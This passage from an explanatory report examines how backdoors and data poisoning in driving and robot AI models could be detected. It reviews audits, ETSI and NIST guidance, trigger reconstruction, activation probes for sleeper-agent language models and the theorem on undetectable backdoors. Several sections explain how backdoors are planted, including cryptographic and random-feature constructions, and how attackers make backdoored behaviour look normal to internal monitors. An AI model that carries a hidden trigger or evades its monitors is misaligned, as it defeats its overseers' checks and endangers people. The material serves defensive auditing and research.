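| The same requirement, with an attack as the worst case | Accuracy above 90% when an attacker alters the pixels of each image | Failed, with about 21% | Yes, if it resisted this kind of attack |
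| Training, test and evaluation data are independent | Review of the documents, code and data | Passed | Yes, if one dishonest vendor supplied all the data |
| The model's decisions can be explained | Highlight the parts of 60 images per class that influenced the model most | Passed | Yes, if no image had the trigger |

The failures are encouraging in one respect, because they show the audit can expose ordinary weaknesses. The team used the 90% threshold only as an illustration and says experts would have to justify the figure for a real car.

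The explanation test comes closest to a search for backdoors. If a striped post beside a sign controlled the classifier's answer, the highlighted area would move to the post, but only on an image that included one. A sticker on the sign could go unnoticed even on an image that included it. The team expected the model to rely on the sign's picture, colour or shape, but found that it relied mainly on the centre of the image, where a sticker could easily be.

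Alagarswamy and colleagues name data poisoning as a threat, but none of the three requirements they audited tests for it. B2B Cyber Security reports that a follow-up project, AIMobilityAudit, set out to develop concrete test criteria.

In *Cybersecurity Objectives for Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, from a French project, Bannour, Cassou-Mounat and colleagues first identify threats, then write requirements against them, and then define how to evaluate each one. For poisoning, starting with threats seems better than rewording safety standards, because standards written without attackers in mind contain little about it.

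### What other guidance asks for

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) addresses poisoning more directly. ETSI is a European standards body for telecommunications and digital technology. The standard covers AI in any industry, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it.

Developers following the standard must keep an inventory of their assets and analyse threats, and ETSI recommends that the analysis include data poisoning. Developers must also check their data, and repeat the checks when they revise a model through user feedback or continuous learning. A carmaker that retrains on fleet recordings would probably have to check those recordings.

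ETSI expects that developers will discover poisoned data after training, "if at all". They must therefore document where public training data came from, how they obtained it and how they used it. ETSI recommends recording at least the source and the time of download, so that developers can tell whether a reported attack affected their copy.

The rules are looser for purchased data. The standard requires an audit trail for datasets and an assessment of outside providers, but only recommends documenting the sources of training data in general. In the lane-keeping example, the supplier would have to document a public dataset of driving recordings, but could probably comply without noting who labelled each image.

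The standard requires anyone who plans to use a released model to rerun its evaluations. This could reveal that somebody had swapped the file for a much worse model, but it probably wouldn't reveal a backdoor. The standard also requires security testing before release and recommends independent testers, but it doesn't specify a test for backdoors.

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024) surveys defenses and uses "poisoning" more narrowly than many researchers do. In ETSI's usage, poisoning makes a model less accurate, while a backdoor adds malicious behaviour, with or without poisoned data. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025) also lists the two as separate attacks.

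The distinction could mislead an auditor. ETSI considers poisoning easy to detect in testing if driving conditions are stable, the model rarely changes and the test set is large and representative. But if a contract required only "tests for poisoning", a supplier could cite this advice, run an accuracy test and miss the backdoor triggered by the striped post.

The survey lists several approaches to backdoors, including better data, removal of suspicious data, trigger detection and model repair. It warns that protecting the data supply chain can be infeasible where attackers are active. The backdoor defenses in its reference list date from 2017 to 2021, before the attacks on robot policies. Another ETSI report, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI*, describes many ways to generate adversarial examples. These methods search for weaknesses near a given input, so they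 could easily miss a trigger that changes a large part of the scene.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy describes the limits of backdoor defenses more openly. It notes that researchers designed most of them for image classifiers and fixed trigger patterns, and that they have difficulty with triggers based on an object's meaning or on a change to the whole image. With a trigger based on meaning, a robot might misbehave whenever it sees any red mug.

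The oldest of these documents is the 2021 report by Dede and colleagues for ENISA and the Joint Research Centre (JRC), which recommends systematic security validation of AI models and data. A JRC policy brief says vehicle testing needs to account for AI. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) proposed a security audit structure that covers poisoning. Auditors would first rate how concrete a threat is on four levels, from theoretical research to exploitation in practice. Backdoors in vehicles haven't reached the top level, since nobody has recorded a real attack.

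A backdoor test could still become part of prEN 18282, the draft European standard on AI cybersecurity. The draft's Slovenian edition, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, is dated July 2026.

### Access to data and weights

A tester's choice of methods depends on what the supplier hands over.

| Test | What the tester needs | Who has it in the lane-keeping example |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance records and inventories | Records of datasets, labels and pretrained weights | The supplier, if it kept them |
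| Outlier removal | The training data and a model trained on it | The supplier |
| Trigger reconstruction | The weights and some clean images | The supplier, or the carmaker if the contract provides the weights |
| Inspection of internal activity | The network's internal values while it runs | The supplier, or the carmaker with the same access |
| Clean fine-tuning | The weights, trusted data and time to validate the new model | The supplier, or a well-equipped carmaker |

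A carmaker that buys a sealed camera unit may have none of these. It can show the camera different scenes and watch the steering command, which amounts to guessing the trigger.

### Tracing and cleaning the data

Provenance records and inventories help a company trace affected models once somebody reports a problem, but they don't detect backdoors. For example, if a repository announces that an intruder replaced a file of pretrained weights between 3 and 9 May, a supplier that recorded the file's download date and hash can quickly tell whether it has the bad version.

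ETSI's survey cites a 2017 method by Baracaldo and colleagues in which the developer groups data by source, trains the model with and without each group, and discards groups that make it worse on trusted tests. This could expose a vendor whose labels were generally bad, but it would miss the vendor of the striped-post images, because removing those images would barely change the model's score on ordinary roads.

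Outlier removal looks for training examples that the network represents in an unusual way. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Madry (2018) gave each example a score:

$$s_i=\big((r_i-\bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$$

Here $r_i$ is the network's internal representation of example $i$, $\bar r$ is the average representation, and $v$ is the direction in which the representations vary most. The developer removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the network.

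The method needs the poisoned examples to influence $v$. If they make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the data and lie a distance $\delta$ from the clean ones, they add about $\varepsilon\delta^2$ to the variance in that direction. To stand out from natural variation with standard deviation $\sigma$, they need roughly

$$\delta>\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$$

The required distance is about 13 standard deviations for 20 poisoned images among 3,626, as in one of Han and colleagues' tests. For 250 among ten million, it is 200, so the method would probably fail. A supplier with good provenance records could instead check each vendor's data separately. If all 250 poisoned images were in one batch of 10,000, the required distance would fall to about six standard deviations.

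Removing outliers from driving data can also remove unusual scenes that a model needs to learn, such as an overturned lorry or a child in a fancy-dress costume.

*Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports more promising results, but for a different attack. Poisoned training data made a sign classifier much less accurate overall, and a modified training method restored correct predictions. An ordinary accuracy test would have revealed this attack, so the result doesn't show that the defense would remove a backdoor.

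### Searching for the trigger

Trigger reconstruction works backwards from the output. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), an early and influential method, searches for the smallest patch that makes a classifier give the same answer for every image. For a target answer $t$, it solves

$$\min_{m,p}\ \sum_x \ell\big(f_\theta((1-m)\odot x+m\odot p),\,t\big)+\mu\lVert m\rVert_1$$

where $p$ is the patch's pattern, $m$ marks which pixels it covers, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The last term, weighted by $\mu$, favours small patches. If one answer needs a far smaller patch than the others, the tester suspects a backdoor. A classifier with 43 kinds of traffic sign needs 43 searches.

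A steering policy has no list of classes to compare. A tester could search for a patch that turns the wheel three degrees left, then repeat the search for other angles. But networks without backdoors are also vulnerable to adversarial patches, so finding one wouldn't prove there was a backdoor. The difference may not matter much for safety, since a carmaker should deal with either weakness if an attacker could use it on a road.

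State Backdoor uses a robot arm's starting position as its trigger, and one of the driving attacks uses the movements of nearby cars. Neither involves a patch that a tester could reconstruct, so the tester would have to search over positions or manoeuvres instead of pixels.

Trigger searches have made more progress on language models. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) prompt a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, which can include the trigger, and then look for signs of a backdoor in its internal activity. The method needs the model's weights and works best when the trigger always produces the same output. It might work on robot policies whose trigger is a phrase in the instruction, but a robot's movements vary with the scene, and a policy trained to output movements may no longer reproduce text.

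### Inspecting and retraining the model

A monitor can also watch a network's internal activity while it runs, which ETSI's baseline standard recommends where it would help. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used linear classifiers to detect when backdoored language models were about to misbehave. The best classifier scored above 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, and cautioned that this may have made the misbehaviour unusually easy to detect.

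BadVLA's unusual internal features make it a promising target for such a monitor, but an attacker who controls training can also train the model to evade detection. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) showed in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that attackers can often make harmful behaviour look normal to these monitors. An annotator who only alters labels has no direct way to do this, so monitoring is more useful against a dishonest annotator than a dishonest model developer.

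Clean fine-tuning is meant to remove a backdoor without anyone having to find it first. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, it greatly weakened BadVLA but not their own attack, which they had designed to survive such fine-tuning.

A supplier that doesn't know the trigger can't measure whether fine-tuning removed the backdoor. It can only confirm that the model drives well, which the backdoored model also did. The fine-tuned model must also be validated again, so a carmaker might reasonably prefer to spend the time on an independent position check.

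False alarms are another problem if a regulator requires a scan of every model. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner detects 95% of backdoors but also flags 5% of clean models. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag about 51, and about 50 of those would be clean. A pass would be more informative, since only about one passing model in 19,000 would have a backdoor. That figure holds only if attackers don't test their models against the same scanner first.

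### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors can defeat every practical test of a finished model. Their attacker is a company that trains a classifier for a customer. Let $h$ be an honestly trained model and $\tilde h$ a backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test $T$ that runs in a feasible time,

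$$\big|\Pr[T(h)=1]-\Pr[T(\tilde h)=1]\big|\le \text{negl}(n)$$

The right-hand side shrinks extremely fast as the security parameter $n$ grows, where $n$ is similar to the length of a secret key. This means that no feasible test does noticeably better than guessing.

The paper gives two main constructions. One works on any classifier and assumes that secure digital signatures exist. The attacker adds a component that reads part of the input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model outputs the answer the attacker chose; otherwise it behaves normally. A customer who can only run the model would have to forge a signature to find an input that exposes the backdoor. Someone who can examine the weights might notice the extra component.

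The other construction stays hidden even from a customer who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple type of network that computes random features of the input,

$$\phi_i(x)=\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)$$

and classifies by the sign of a weighted sum of them. An honest company draws the vectors $g_i$ from a normal distribution. The attacker picks a secret direction $\gamma$ and draws them so that each $g_i\cdot\gamma$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $\gamma$ to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn:

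$$\phi_i(x+\gamma)\approx-\phi_i(x)$$

Every feature changes sign, so the classification flips. The attacker needs to tamper only with the random numbers and can train on clean data as usual. Distinguishing these vectors from untampered ones would require solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which cryptographers have good reason to believe is infeasible.

The paper also shows that an attacker can build a network whose backdoor survives further training by gradient descent, the standard method. Fine-tuning on clean data therefore isn't guaranteed to remove a backdoor.

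The theorem doesn't cover the annotator in the lane-keeping example, who controls neither the training nor the random numbers. Backdoors planted only through data may still be hard to find, but these constructions don't show that such backdoors are undetectable. The stronger construction also depends on a layer of random features that stays fixed, whereas developers normally train all or most layers of a driving model.

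The triggers also differ. A digital signature becomes invalid if a single bit changes, so it is a poor trigger for a camera on a moving car, which never records exactly the same pixels twice. An attacker who could feed data straight into the car's computer would avoid this problem. A roadside trigger has to work at many distances and in different light, so a tester has many chances to activate it in simulation if the simulator includes a similar object.

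Some defenses work without detecting the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues describe adding random noise to the input and averaging the model's answers, which can cancel a backdoor that depends on a very small change. Noise strong enough to hide a striped post would probably hide the lane markings too. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that a user can remove even undetectable backdoors when the correct answers follow certain simple mathematical patterns. Steering from camera images is unlikely to follow such patterns. Safeguards outside the network, such as a steering limiter, still work.

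A regulator therefore can't reasonably ask a supplier to prove by testing that a model has no backdoor, but it could ask how well the supplier's tests find backdoors of a stated kind. Independent testers could plant backdoors with different roadside triggers in 60 copies of a lane-keeping model and mix them with clean copies. If the supplier found all 60 with few false alarms, the regulator could be 95% confident that the supplier's method detects at least about 95% of backdoors like those.
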